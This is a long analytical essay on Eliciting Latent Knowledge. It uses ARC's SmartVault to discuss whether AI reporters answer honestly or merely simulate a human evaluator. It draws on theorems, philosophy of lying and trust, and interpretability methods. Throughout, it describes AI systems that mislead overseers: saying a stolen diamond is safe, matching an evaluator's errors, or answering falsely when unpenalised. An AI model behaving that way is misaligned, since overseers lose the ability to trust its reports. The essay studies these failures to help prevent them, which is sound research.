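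Now suppose the engineer also approves four out of five programs that contain a certain subtle memory bug. An agent that recognises the bug believes such a program is incorrect, but it is rewarded 80% of the time for answering "correct" and only 20% of the time for answering honestly. Under the same technical conditions as Theorem 4.1, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. This makes ARC's point about labelling errors more precise, since only predictable errors give the simulator an advantage. But a single predictable error in training is enough, because an honest agent must answer honestly every time.

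Theorem 5.2 deals with feedback that is perfect throughout training. It assumes the following:

1. The reward in training depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on any distribution used in training.
3. It does make mistakes on at least one distribution outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

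A training strategy is the developers' choice of reward, data and learning algorithm. It is called indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals. One gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and the other gives a point for matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are best for both goals there. An agent that always pursues the second goal is therefore also robustly capable at the first on the training distributions. An indifferent strategy may produce any agent that meets this standard, including this one. On new distributions where the evaluator makes mistakes, such as code with bugs too subtle for the engineer, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong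 answer. Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Economists have designed incentives that lead people to reveal private information, but similar incentives would not work for ELK. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works only if the auctioneer actually hands over the object. ELK requires a system that stays honest after training, when its answers may bring it no reward. In the SmartVault, nobody could base a reward on whether the answer about a perfectly faked diamond was true, because nobody would know.

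### What the impossibility result covers

Theorem 5.2 is easier to prove than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it assumes indifference, meaning that a training strategy may produce any agent that is perfect in training. If the evaluation simulator is one of those agents, the conclusion follows almost at once. The theorem shows that perfect answers in training do not by themselves guarantee an honest agent. It does not give the probability that training produces the simulator, or rule out a strategy that nearly always produces an honest agent.

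Real training may not be indifferent between honest agents and simulators. Gradient descent might favour whichever is simpler. But indifference depends partly on what developers know. A preference for honesty gives them no assurance if they don't know about it, so they need a reason to believe their method favours the honest agent.

According to the paper's abstract, the result covers feedback-based strategies that depend "only on agent behaviour". It does not rule out methods that use a system's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, to provide feedback. The theorem also does not cover ARC's penalties on complexity and late computation if they favour one agent over another. The case against these penalties rests on ARC's counterexamples, which depend on particular assumptions about the predictor. Later experiments test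 whether reading models' internal states works in practice.

The formal model also makes one part of the problem easier than in ARC's version. It assumes that the subjective and objective models contain the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that each question names exactly one variable. If the question is about the diamond, the agent already has a variable for it, so the map c is unnecessary and an honest agent looks up the variable's most probable value.

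This strengthens the negative result, since the selection problem remains even when translation takes no effort. But it limits what Theorem 4.1 can show about the SmartVault, where the predictor may have variables only for positions and voltages, and none for the diamond. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without assuming shared variables, it is hard even to define an honest answer about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

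## Whether a translated answer counts as an honest statement

Friedl and colleagues can call an answer honest if the agent assigns probabilities to the facts and gives the most probable answer. When people call somebody honest, they usually also assume that she believes something, that she is making a statement, that the belief behind it is her own, and that others can have reason to trust her. Neither reporter clearly meets all of these conditions, and the translator does not always do better than the simulator.

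### Belief

The predictor is the obvious place to look for a belief that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that together would make it hard to deny that a model "knows" one answer is worse than another. Some concern the question. It must be plainly about something in the world that has observable effects people roughly understand, and the two answers must be very different. The model must also understand how people talk about the subject well enough to answer correctly when people can work out the answer themselves, which rules out the excuse that it misunderstood the question.

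The other signs concern the model's own task. The fact has to matter to the forecast, and some feature of the model's computation has to improve the model's score by tracking that fact. In the case at hand, the model's forecast must also score much better in the actual world than the same forecast would have in a world where the other answer was right.

Read strictly, that last sign is harder to satisfy than it looks. It is present when the owner asks whether the camera is showing the room. If the camera had been showing the room, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal, and the predictor's forecast of a diamond would have been badly wrong. The forecast succeeds because of the tampering, so it is natural to say that the predictor knows about the tampering. But the sign is absent when the owner asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal. If the thief had taped the photograph to the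 lens and left the diamond where it was, the footage would have been the same and the forecast just as good.

This is a reason to ask about the camera as well as the diamond, but it does not show that the predictor is ignorant of the theft. Christiano and colleagues do not treat any of the signs as necessary, and the predictor may have to represent where the diamond went to forecast something else, such as an alarm in the corridor. They leave the final decision about what a model knows to human judgment, and accept that someone might construct a case where every sign is present but the model intuitively still does not know.

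Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to be more systematic about belief in language models. Researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts. A forecaster who announces a probability x of rain might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. If she thinks the probability is 0.7, she can expect to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7 but only 70 by announcing that rain is certain. A language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models behaved in too few ways for anyone to infer stable beliefs from behaviour alone, because the models only produced text and did no long-term planning. That reason has weakened, since many models now act as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But researchers can still examine a model's internal state far more closely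 than a person's, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model says.

They set four standards that such a representation can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy, meaning that the beliefs researchers decode from the model should mostly be true on subjects where it ought to have true beliefs. But many other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes, small separate models that read a language model's internal state, to recognise true sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently learned something other than truth.

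The second standard is coherence. If a model gives "Paris is in France" a high probability, it should give the negation a low one, and rewording the sentence should not change its probability. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe, or of what someone watching the vault's footage would believe, might also be coherent.

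Uniformity, the third standard, requires the same decoding method to work on every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers could not extend a method from facts they can check to facts they cannot. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the internal direction separating true from false could differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

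The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Suppose they push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then advises somebody going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella. That would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief.

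ARC's predictor does well on the use criterion, since the theft affects its forecast. Uniformity is harder to satisfy, because the predictor has only positions and voltages, with no sentence "the diamond is gone" to mark as true, and the map c may need a long, separate definition for each human concept. Herrmann and Levinstein want the concept of belief to be useful to people interpreting a model, so a representation that nobody can decode does not qualify as a belief, even if it plays the right part inside the model. They add that better decoding methods could change this. A working direct translator would therefore help make it true that the predictor believes the diamond is gone.

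Christiano and colleagues treat the predictor as already knowing about the theft, whether or not anyone can read that knowledge. This usage is better for the vault's owner, because a requirement that models disclose their beliefs would not protect him if an unreadable model counted as having none.

The four standards give an odd result for the human simulator. It works out a value for "the diamond is safe" and answers from it. In the settled cases that researchers can check, this value is as accurate as the translator's. It is about as coherent as a person's beliefs, researchers can read it the same way for every question, and it determines the answer. If this is enough for belief, the simulator believes that the stolen diamond is safe, and it is sincere but mistaken. The value could instead represent what a viewer would think, in which case it is correct but answers the wrong question. Or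 the simulator may have no beliefs at all, because it does nothing with the value except print it. Researchers cannot use the settled cases to choose between these descriptions, because the answers and values fit all three.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, treats a false statement as dishonest if the system assesses it as false, and as merely incompetent if the system assesses it as true. Where researchers cannot determine the system's assessment, the paper calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

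The word "operationally" is important here. People called one another liars long before brain scans existed, and they still rely mostly on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues' definition also gives a definite answer whenever an agent has a subjective model, even if nobody can see that model. Song and colleagues' remark does rule out a developer's assurance that a model is honest when she cannot tell what it assesses as true, because she can then say only that she has not caught it in a lie.

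### Statement and intention

Even if the human simulator has beliefs, it is not necessarily lying when it says the stolen diamond is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions in the traditional definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone, and intends that person to believe it.

The first condition already requires beliefs and intentions. On a commonly accepted definition, a speaker states something by uttering words they believe have that meaning in some language, intending the listener to recognise that they are using the words that way. A reporter that prints "safe" because training favoured that output meets neither requirement, unless we have already credited it with beliefs about English and intentions towards its readers. The same is true of the translator when it prints "gone". If the simulator cannot lie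 because it makes no statements, the translator cannot be sincere for the same reason.

Even if both answers count as statements, the simulator's answer does not meet the second condition for lying, because a liar must believe that what she says is false, not merely fail to believe that it is true. The encyclopedia's example is a beggar who says "All my children need medical attention" when he has no children and thinks the sentence is therefore neither true nor false. He may be trying to deceive, but by the traditional definition he is not lying. Similarly, the simulator never concludes that the diamond is gone, so it does not believe that its answer is false.

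Philosophers dispute the fourth condition. According to the abstract of *Lying and Deception*, several have recently argued that a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. On their view, we could call a machine's answer a lie without showing that the machine intended to deceive, which is doubtful. But the simulator would still have to believe that its answer was false.

In Bernard Williams's terms, the simulator's fault is closer to a lack of accuracy than to insincerity. According to the review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sincerity is the virtue of expressing to others what one actually believes, and accuracy involves weighing the evidence for and against a belief before accepting it. Williams imagines a simple society, a "state of nature", in which people need both virtues to come to trust one another. A scout who reports what he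 saw is no use if he did not look carefully. Similarly, the simulator has access to the predictor's whole state but uses only the part that a viewer will see. The comparison is loose, since accuracy is a virtue of people who take care over their beliefs, and the simulator takes none. But it explains why "insincere" sounds wrong for the simulator, even though its answers are unacceptable.

The better case for calling the answer dishonest concerns the whole system. The SmartVault contains a record of the theft, yet it outputs "the diamond is safe". People might likewise accuse the company in the factory example of lying, even though its spokesperson had not lied. Some critics of the traditional definition go further. Smith, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts any behaviour as lying if its function is to misinform other people or keep the truth from them. This definition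 does not mention belief, so one can ask whether it fits the vault without first deciding whether the vault believes anything.

The simulator's false answer about the forgery becomes part of how the plan works, though at first it looks like a side effect of training. Training selected the simulator because its answers matched people's labels, and those labels were true. But the vault's search procedure looks for plans that the judges will approve, and once the judges consult the reporter, they approve a plan only if the answer is "safe". The search will then accept any plan that produces this answer, including one that lets a thief put up a good enough forgery.

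The search would have accepted a plan that really protected the diamond just as readily, but this objection applies to many human liars too. A man who invents an excuse for being late would usually have been just as happy with a genuine one. A more serious objection is that nobody in the vault corresponds to the man. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) illustrates this with Cooper, a detective who wants to learn the secrets of a flat-earth society. He cannot lie, and the society tests new members with a lie detector, so he swallows a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat. At the meeting he says that it is flat, passes the test and hears the secrets.

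Cooper's remark is honest taken by itself, since he believes it, but it is part of a dishonest plan to deceive the society, which he made before he took the pill. An ignorant reporter attached to a knowing predictor resembles Cooper during the meeting. Nothing in the vault resembles Cooper before the meeting, because nobody made the reporter ignorant so that it could mislead people without lying. Training merely failed to make it informative. If a company, or an agent inside the system, had chosen an ignorant reporter for that purpose, the charge of dishonesty would be fair. Without such a planner, one can reasonably call the vault deceptive, meaning that it gets its plans approved by producing false beliefs, but nobody in it says anything they do not believe.

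### Speaker and knower

In the SmartVault, one component holds the knowledge and another reports it, much as a witness in court might testify through an interpreter. An interpreter who correctly translates a witness's lie has done nothing wrong. If she misunderstands a word of truthful testimony, the jury hears something false although nobody has lied. We call a good interpreter faithful or accurate. Her honesty is a separate matter, which depends on things like whether she would mistranslate for a bribe.

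The direct translator resembles the interpreter, so it is not a serious problem that it may lack beliefs of its own. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow the example of a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution because her job requires it. She does not seem dishonest when she says things she does not believe, because her pupils rely on her for what the scientific evidence supports, not for her own opinions. The owner of the vault likewise relies on the reporter for what the predictor has worked out, and the human simulator fails in this role even if it "believes" its answer.

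Speaking for a predictor can mean reporting that it believes something or asserting the thing it believes. A related proposal helps make this distinction clear. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would take a full description of another AI system's workings and list that system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, over time. An entry in the log might read "the system believes that the diamond is gone", whereas the direct translator would answer "the diamond is gone".

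A log entry about what the predictor believes can be true when the translator's answer about the diamond is false. Suppose the predictor believes that the diamond is gone, but it is still on its pedestal behind the forged photograph. The log entry is true because it correctly records that belief. The translator's answer, that the diamond is gone, is a perfect translation of the belief but is false. The translator has made an honest mistake if it is a speaker in its own right, but no mistake if it is an instrument for reading the predictor. ARC wants answers about the diamond, but it judges a reporter by whether a better answer was available from what the predictor "knows". Its requirement is therefore closer to the standard for a log than the wording of the answers suggests.

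In a chat model, a single network both represents the facts and writes the answer. This makes the untruthfulness condition much easier to meet, because the same system may represent the diamond as gone and say that it is safe. Song and colleagues' distinction between dishonesty and incompetence also works better here than in the vault, where the predictor assesses the answer as false and the reporter perhaps assesses nothing.

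But a single network can still contain something like a predictor and a simulator. One part might track the diamond while another predicts what a reader would believe, and the answer might come only from the second part. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use suggests a possible way to distinguish this from a lie. Researchers could change the network's representation of the theft without changing its expectation of the footage. A human simulator's answer should stay the same, because it depends only on the footage. But Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model trying to deceive, like a truthful one, does better with more true beliefs. If the model was lying about the theft, changing its belief should therefore change either its answer or the story it tells to support it. The test would not be conclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is difficult to establish whether a model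 uses a belief, because nobody has a good general picture of how language models decide what to say.

Christiano and colleagues expect that in more advanced systems the predictor may contain inner models. It might train a smaller model to simulate some kind of object quickly, or use an inner model to plan its own reasoning. These models may contain knowledge that a reporter for the outer system can't access. The reporter could try to train a second reporter for the inner model, but the second might be a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think that a realistic system may contain a "complicated and fuzzy mess" of such models, in which case there may be no single answer to what the system believes.

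They also worry about a system that reasons about how to score well in training and can recognise cases that could not have come up there. It might answer correctly whenever a wrong answer could lower its score, and unpredictably otherwise. If it used its knowledge of the theft to decide when it could answer "safe" without being penalised, it would be much closer to a liar than the plain simulator is, because it would have both a contrary belief and a reason not to express it.

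The verdict changes again if someone attaches a direct translator to an agent that is trying to deceive. Suppose the vault's planner chooses the taped photograph because of what it will make the judges believe. The planner is then deceptive, but it has not lied by the traditional definition, because a lie requires a statement made in conventional signs and a photograph represents by resemblance. When the judges ask about the diamond, the direct translator answers "gone", so they learn the truth from a system whose planner was trying to hide it from them.

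Nobody would praise the planner's honesty, any more than they would praise a spy for what the police hear on his tapped phone. Yet if the translator's answer counts as the system's answer, it is honest in the thin sense. It is better to describe the agent as both deceptive and legible. It may be only partly legible, because the question was about the diamond, and the answer "gone" reveals the theft but not any intention to hide it. A complete thought log would also include that intention.

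### Trust

Two recent accounts define honesty in terms of trust, which might seem to avoid the search for beliefs inside a machine. Howard and Laskowski model honesty on playing a game by its rules. They define being honest as "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow" (quoted in University of Maryland, *Nick in Political Philosophy*, 2026). Stairs (2024), in *Honesty and Trust*, describes an earlier version as the "constitutive norm and trust" model. A constitutive norm is a rule that makes an activity what it is, as the rules of chess do for chess.

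In the full definition, which Nejati-Mehr and colleagues quote, an honest act upholds the trust to which another person is entitled under the unspoken agreement that governs the activity. A dishonest act violates that trust by culpably breaking the agreement's norms. This explains why bluffing in poker is not dishonest but stacking the deck is, and how one act can be both honest and dishonest. If an accountant has promised her boss to lie to the auditors, telling the lie is honest toward her boss and dishonest toward the auditors.

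A reporter's rule might be to answer from what the predictor has concluded. The direct translator follows this rule, so its answers are honest if a reporter can be entrusted with anything. The human simulator breaks the rule, so its answers are not honest. They are not dishonest by Howard and Laskowski's definition either, because the simulator had no choice and did not know of the rule, and so is not culpable.

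Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that this account ties honesty too closely to moral duty. One of their counterexamples is Connor, who notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his partner's profits although they had agreed on 16%. Pointing out the error is exceptionally honest because it is more than she was entitled to expect of him. Conversely, someone who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding does nothing blameworthy, but the lie is still dishonest.

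They therefore define an honest act as one suitable for building or maintaining trust, because it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in what they are doing together. A dishonest act instead gives objective reasons for distrust. These reasons are objective in that a fully informed, well-meaning bystander would consider them when advising the other person, whatever that person thinks.

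This definition would count the human simulator as dishonest, even though it is blameless, because a bystander who knew how it produced its answers would certainly warn the owner not to trust it about forgeries. However, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe dishonesty in speech as an intentional failure to cooperate. By that description, the simulator would again not be dishonest, since it intends nothing. Their general definition and their remark about speech give the same result for human liars, but different results for a speaker that systematically misleads people without intending to.

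The account of speech relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought conversation works because speakers follow a Cooperative Principle: they contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. When the purpose is to share information, this means saying what is true and well supported (the maxim of Quality), saying as much as is needed and no more (Quantity), and being relevant and clear. Writers on AI often identify honesty with Quality, or with the part of it that forbids saying what one believes to be false. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that honesty requires the whole principle. Their example is Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away," and rowed past them. He said only what he believed, but on this account he was dishonest because he left out what his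 persecutors needed to know. He was still less dishonest than an outright liar, since the account treats honesty as a matter of degree.

The example shows a gap in the thin definition of honesty. Suppose the thief has the diamond in his bag and has just reached the vault's front door. The owner asks where the diamond is, and the reporter answers "in the building". If the only other option was "outside the building", this was the more probable answer and so honest in the thin sense. But it leaves the owner thinking that all is well, whereas a cooperative speaker would have said that the diamond was in the thief's bag.

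Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a maxim of their own, called Consideration. Suppose Norma has read the weather report and justifiably believes that it will stay dry. Bob asks her about the weather because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Norma knows that her beliefs are sometimes wrong and that Bob would not risk his safety on evidence like hers, so she should not simply tell him that it won't rain. If he were only deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, she could honestly say that it won't rain.

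Suppose a reporter gives only its best guess, and the predictor puts the probability that the diamond is safe at 0.55. "Safe" is then the honest answer under the thin definition. But if the owner is deciding whether to leave the vault unguarded, it is a poor answer by the maxim of Consideration, so the reporter should give the probability or at least add a warning. ARC's rule against knowingly giving a worse answer also seems to favour stating the probability.

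But Consideration complicates the reporter's task, because the speaker has to judge what the listener would be willing to rely on, given what is at stake for him. A direct translator needs only the map c, and has no model of the owner's plans or of what he would count as good evidence. To be considerate, it would need such a model, which is also the main component of a human simulator.

Two further examples show how much depends on the speaker's evidence. Orelia, a Greek general, assures her king that they will win a battle because her usual oracle has said so. She believes that the king trusts oracles as she does, so Nejati-Mehr and colleagues count her as honest, even though the oracle is worthless. A simulator that had access only to the footage would be in a similar position, relying on a source that the owner also trusts. The actual simulator is more like Suze, who is so eager to please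 a friend that she notices only the good points of the music he has written. She sincerely tells him that it is great. She is less than fully honest because she knows she has this tendency and knows that her friend is about to show the music to a producer. The simulator also overlooks evidence available to it, but it is unaware of doing so, which on this account counts in its favour.

These verdicts all depend on trust being an appropriate attitude towards a reporter. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues distinguish trust from reliance. Kant's neighbours, who are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk, only relied on him. If he had slept late, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trust makes betrayal possible, and trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. Honesty and dishonesty therefore apply only to systems that it makes sense to treat as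 persons. A tool is neither honest nor dishonest, so people should ask how reliable it is instead. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues take no position on whether any AI system could be a person, but they hold that a system without agency could not be.

Some philosophers would dispute this restriction. As Nejati-Mehr and colleagues acknowledge, Simion and Kelp argue that an artefact can be trustworthy because its functions give it norms to fulfil, and so obligations of a kind. If they are right, one could call the direct translator honest without supposing that it has a mind. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have commitments or obligations in the sense that trust needs. The dispute may be partly verbal, since both sides can agree on what the translator does and why the owner would want one. But ordinary usage favours the restriction. If the translator failed and the diamond disappeared,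 the owner might well feel betrayed by the company that sold it, but he would only be annoyed with the translator.

A chat assistant is a more plausible object of trust than the translator, but its role is much less clear. People use the same model as a friend, a doctor and a research assistant, and on a cooperative account each role has its own norms of honesty. A therapist, for example, may decline to answer a question that a friend ought to answer. The translator's only role is to put the predictor's conclusions into human terms. Reliability is what matters in that role, and we can measure it only with some standard for when a translation is correct.

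## What a correct translation requires and what it leaves out

A correct translation requires the reporter to describe something as true, false or only probable whenever the predictor represents it that way. But a reporter can meet this requirement in every answer and still output that the owner's stolen diamond is safe, because the requirement doesn't specify which words correspond to which parts of the predictor.

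### Truth under an interpretation

In logic, an interpretation assigns meanings to words. "The diamond is in the vault" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what "the diamond" refers to and what counts as being "in the vault", and it can be true under one interpretation and false under another. The map c gives the reporter its interpretation. It acts as a dictionary that links human words to parts of the predictor, and training may not find the dictionary that people intended.

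Suppose the vault's guard keeps a bicycle in the yard, and the predictor tracks the bicycle as well as the diamond. All the robbers in the training data are clumsy, and every one who gets away with the diamond flees on the bicycle. On nights without a robbery, both stay where they are. Two dictionaries fit all the teacher's answers. In one, the words have their usual meanings. In the other, "the diamond" means the bicycle and "in the vault" means in the yard.

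After training, a skilled robber tapes a photograph to the lens and leaves with the diamond by car. The bicycle is still in the yard, so "the diamond is in the vault" is true under the second dictionary. A reporter that uses this dictionary therefore answers "yes". The reporter looks up the bicycle in the predictor's state and reports what it finds unaltered. It is not a human simulator either, because it has no model of the person watching.

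Native speakers soon correct a learner who misunderstands their language. The predictor can't correct a mistranslation, so all the feedback comes from the teacher, and gradient descent can settle on any translation that makes her answers come out true.

### What more data and simpler dictionaries can fix

The bicycle dictionary would soon fail. On the first night the guard cycles home and leaves the diamond behind, the teacher says "yes" and the dictionary gives "no". Coincidences like this tend to break down as the training cases become more varied.

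If twenty binary digits are enough to write down any candidate definition of "the diamond is in the vault" in the predictor's terms, there are roughly a million candidates. If each wrong one agrees with the teacher only by chance, half the time, the probability that any of them matches the teacher on all of thirty varied nights is about one in a thousand. With forty digits there are about a trillion candidates, and the same thirty nights leave roughly a thousand wrong ones. A penalty on complexity helps by keeping the list of candidates short. A bigger predictor makes the problem worse because it has more parts that a wrong definition could use.

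Extra answers can also be redundant, because a dictionary that makes a set of sentences true also makes true whatever follows logically from them. If the teacher has already said that the diamond is in the vault, she tests nothing new by adding that the diamond or the ruby is in the vault.

A more serious limit is that some wrong definitions agree with the teacher systematically. The predictor may contain a model of the person watching, with a node for whether she believes that the diamond is in the vault. A dictionary could use that node as its entry for "the diamond is in the vault". The entry is short and matches all her labels, including the wrong ones. The resulting reporter is a translator, because it links words to parts of the predictor and reads off their values, but it is also a human simulator, because it answers as she would. More data of the same kind will not rule it out, and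 a complexity penalty may favour it. Christiano and colleagues say that researchers looking for a neuron that tracks the diamond might instead find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron, and suggest that its relationships to other neurons might reveal what it tracks.

A stranger kind of reporter gives words new meanings for each answer. One critic of ARC's approach calls it a "Gödelizer", after the logician Kurt Gödel. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not") has an interpretation that makes them all true, as long as no contradiction follows from them. Logicians can construct such interpretations out of numbers, and the Gödelizer constructs them out of the predictor's parts. When asked whether the diamond is still in place, it first works out what the teacher would say. It then lets "the diamond" stand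 for something that is still in its place if she would say "yes", or something that is missing if she would say "no".

The Gödelizer gives the same answers as the human simulator but does extra work to reach them, so a penalty on complexity or computation should eliminate it first and leave the plain simulator. The critic concedes that the Gödelizer looks contrived. Training might conceivably find a way to generate suitable dictionaries without explicitly simulating the teacher, but nobody has shown that it would. The example is more useful as a test of definitions, because every answer the Gödelizer gives is true of the predictor under some dictionary. Requiring that a reporter never misstate what the predictor represents is therefore not enough. The reporter must also use the intended dictionary for every question.

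### Maps that fit any network

Interpretability researchers have encountered the same problem in real networks. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose a simple algorithm for a task and look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they replace the part of the network's state that supposedly holds one variable with the corresponding part from a run on a different input. The map passes if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is more demanding than checking a reporter's answers because the map must also predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal state.

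This requirement is still too weak if the map can be as complicated as the researchers like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs leave the network in different states. They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model must work out who receives something, for instance by completing "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Their maps passed 100% of the tests on untrained models with random weights. They also fitted an algorithm for the task to the smallest models in the trained Pythia family, which cannot do the task. In both cases, the map must have supplied the ability that the network lacked.

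Researchers avoid the problem if they allow only linear maps, which do little more than take weighted sums. But evidence is growing that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

This choice is harder for ARC's reporter, because the correct definition of "diamond" may itself be very long. A strict limit on complexity would stop a reporter from reporting a diamond that the predictor does not represent, but it might also rule out the correct definition. Christiano and colleagues had already warned that when human concepts are complicated functions of a model's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for.

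More encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as training progressed. The complexity of the map a network needs may therefore be some evidence of whether the network has learned the algorithm, even when a perfect score is not.

### Recognising the intended dictionary

If neither the teacher's answers nor a general preference for simplicity picks out the right dictionary, people need some other way to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, so that they share the predictor's understanding. But the best model may have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". People who used it could predict the video and still be unable to say whether a diamond was in the room. ARC describes this as a return to "square one", where a person has a successful model but doesn't know how to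 use it to answer questions about familiar things.

Christiano and colleagues compare this problem to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in. Discovering the simulation's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. But with the code and a video of ourselves walking around in the simulation, we might find the match between the code and everyday life in a few years, and the match might "click into place" once we had it. They are not satisfied with this hope and want a description of how people would recognise the correct match for any model they might receive.

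Another suggestion is to train the reporter on the answers of interpretability experts who study the predictor's parts directly. Training would then favor a reporter that uses the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes. The experts could track when each concept first appeared during the predictor's training and what it responded to. This history could help them work out what the concept refers to, as the history of a word often does in human language.

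The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use as an example for another purpose, shows how this can work. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Their calculations were about Neptune because Neptune caused the irregularities they were based on. When Johann Galle observed the planet in September 1846, he corrected its calculated position by one degree, but the astronomers had already been referring to the right planet.

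### Reporting a belief or a fact

The day before Galle observed Neptune, a perfect translator of the astronomers' model would have given the calculated position, which was wrong by a degree. A reporter meant to give Neptune's actual position would have needed a telescope. Similarly, a reporter for the vault could aim to say either what the predictor has concluded or what is actually true.

The critic who described the Gödelizer argues that ELK should aim for a reporter that translates what the predictor has concluded. A reporter that aims for the truth has to do its own science, which is much more work than translation. Where it disagrees with the predictor, its answers also no longer show what the predictor has concluded. This argument is strong if the owner mainly wants to catch a system that has taken a fake into account and not told him.

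Even a perfect translator would miss some bad plans. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes cases where the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to work it out. In these cases, some reasonable predictor designs would still lead to the answer "yes", the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where it physically is. If the predictor has drawn the wrong conclusion, a correct translation will repeat it.

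The SmartVault could select a plan that loses the diamond without any part of the system having represented the loss. Its search procedure is separate from its predictor and accepts any plan that produces a good forecast and a good answer. The argument that a system cannot exploit a fact it does not know is reassuring about a single agent that makes its own plans, but it does not rule out this failure. The owner therefore also needs evidence that the predictor is accurate about the vault, which a translation cannot provide.

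### Narrow elicitation

Even a correct translation can express only concepts that people already have. Narrow elicitation covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose answers would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit, even if it means that people have no way to ask about some important events.

They think this may be enough because achieving a good future resembles protecting the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can let their future selves answer the hard questions about what they want. In the meantime, the questions that matter are mundane, such as whether people are alive and healthy. Correct answers aren't needed in borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive, something has already gone wrong.

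In particular, the reporter should be able to distinguish between explanations of why people look safe on camera. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and the camera works, but the camera might instead be filming a moving picture, lifelike automata, or actors trained to seem happy. A moving picture could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their normal business, someone must have made it do so. In these other cases, the reporter has to say that the ordinary explanation is false. It does not have to describe the real one, and Christiano and colleagues would even let it say that the scene came about by chance.

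They test this standard on a chair. An AI system might describe the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago, it should still say "yes", since in her model the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. Suppose instead that someone had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one. The system would be plainly wrong to say that the chair has been there the whole time and that nothing has happened to it. It would also be wrong to say this if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. The chair would look the same because someone chose matching pieces, even if philosophers could argue about whether it is still the same chair.

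The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* turns this idea into a strategy of finding the normal reason why the diamond appears on camera, then checking whether that reason still applies. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. A diamond normally keeps its arrangement of atoms because small disturbances cannot dislodge them. The swap is an enormous disturbance engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged, so the normal reason does not apply. If the diamond continues to appear for the normal reason, the Alignment Research Center thinks it plausible to define the robber's action as not stealing it. This approach might avoid part of the dictionary problem, since it compares reasons and may not need a definition of "diamond" in the predictor's terms.

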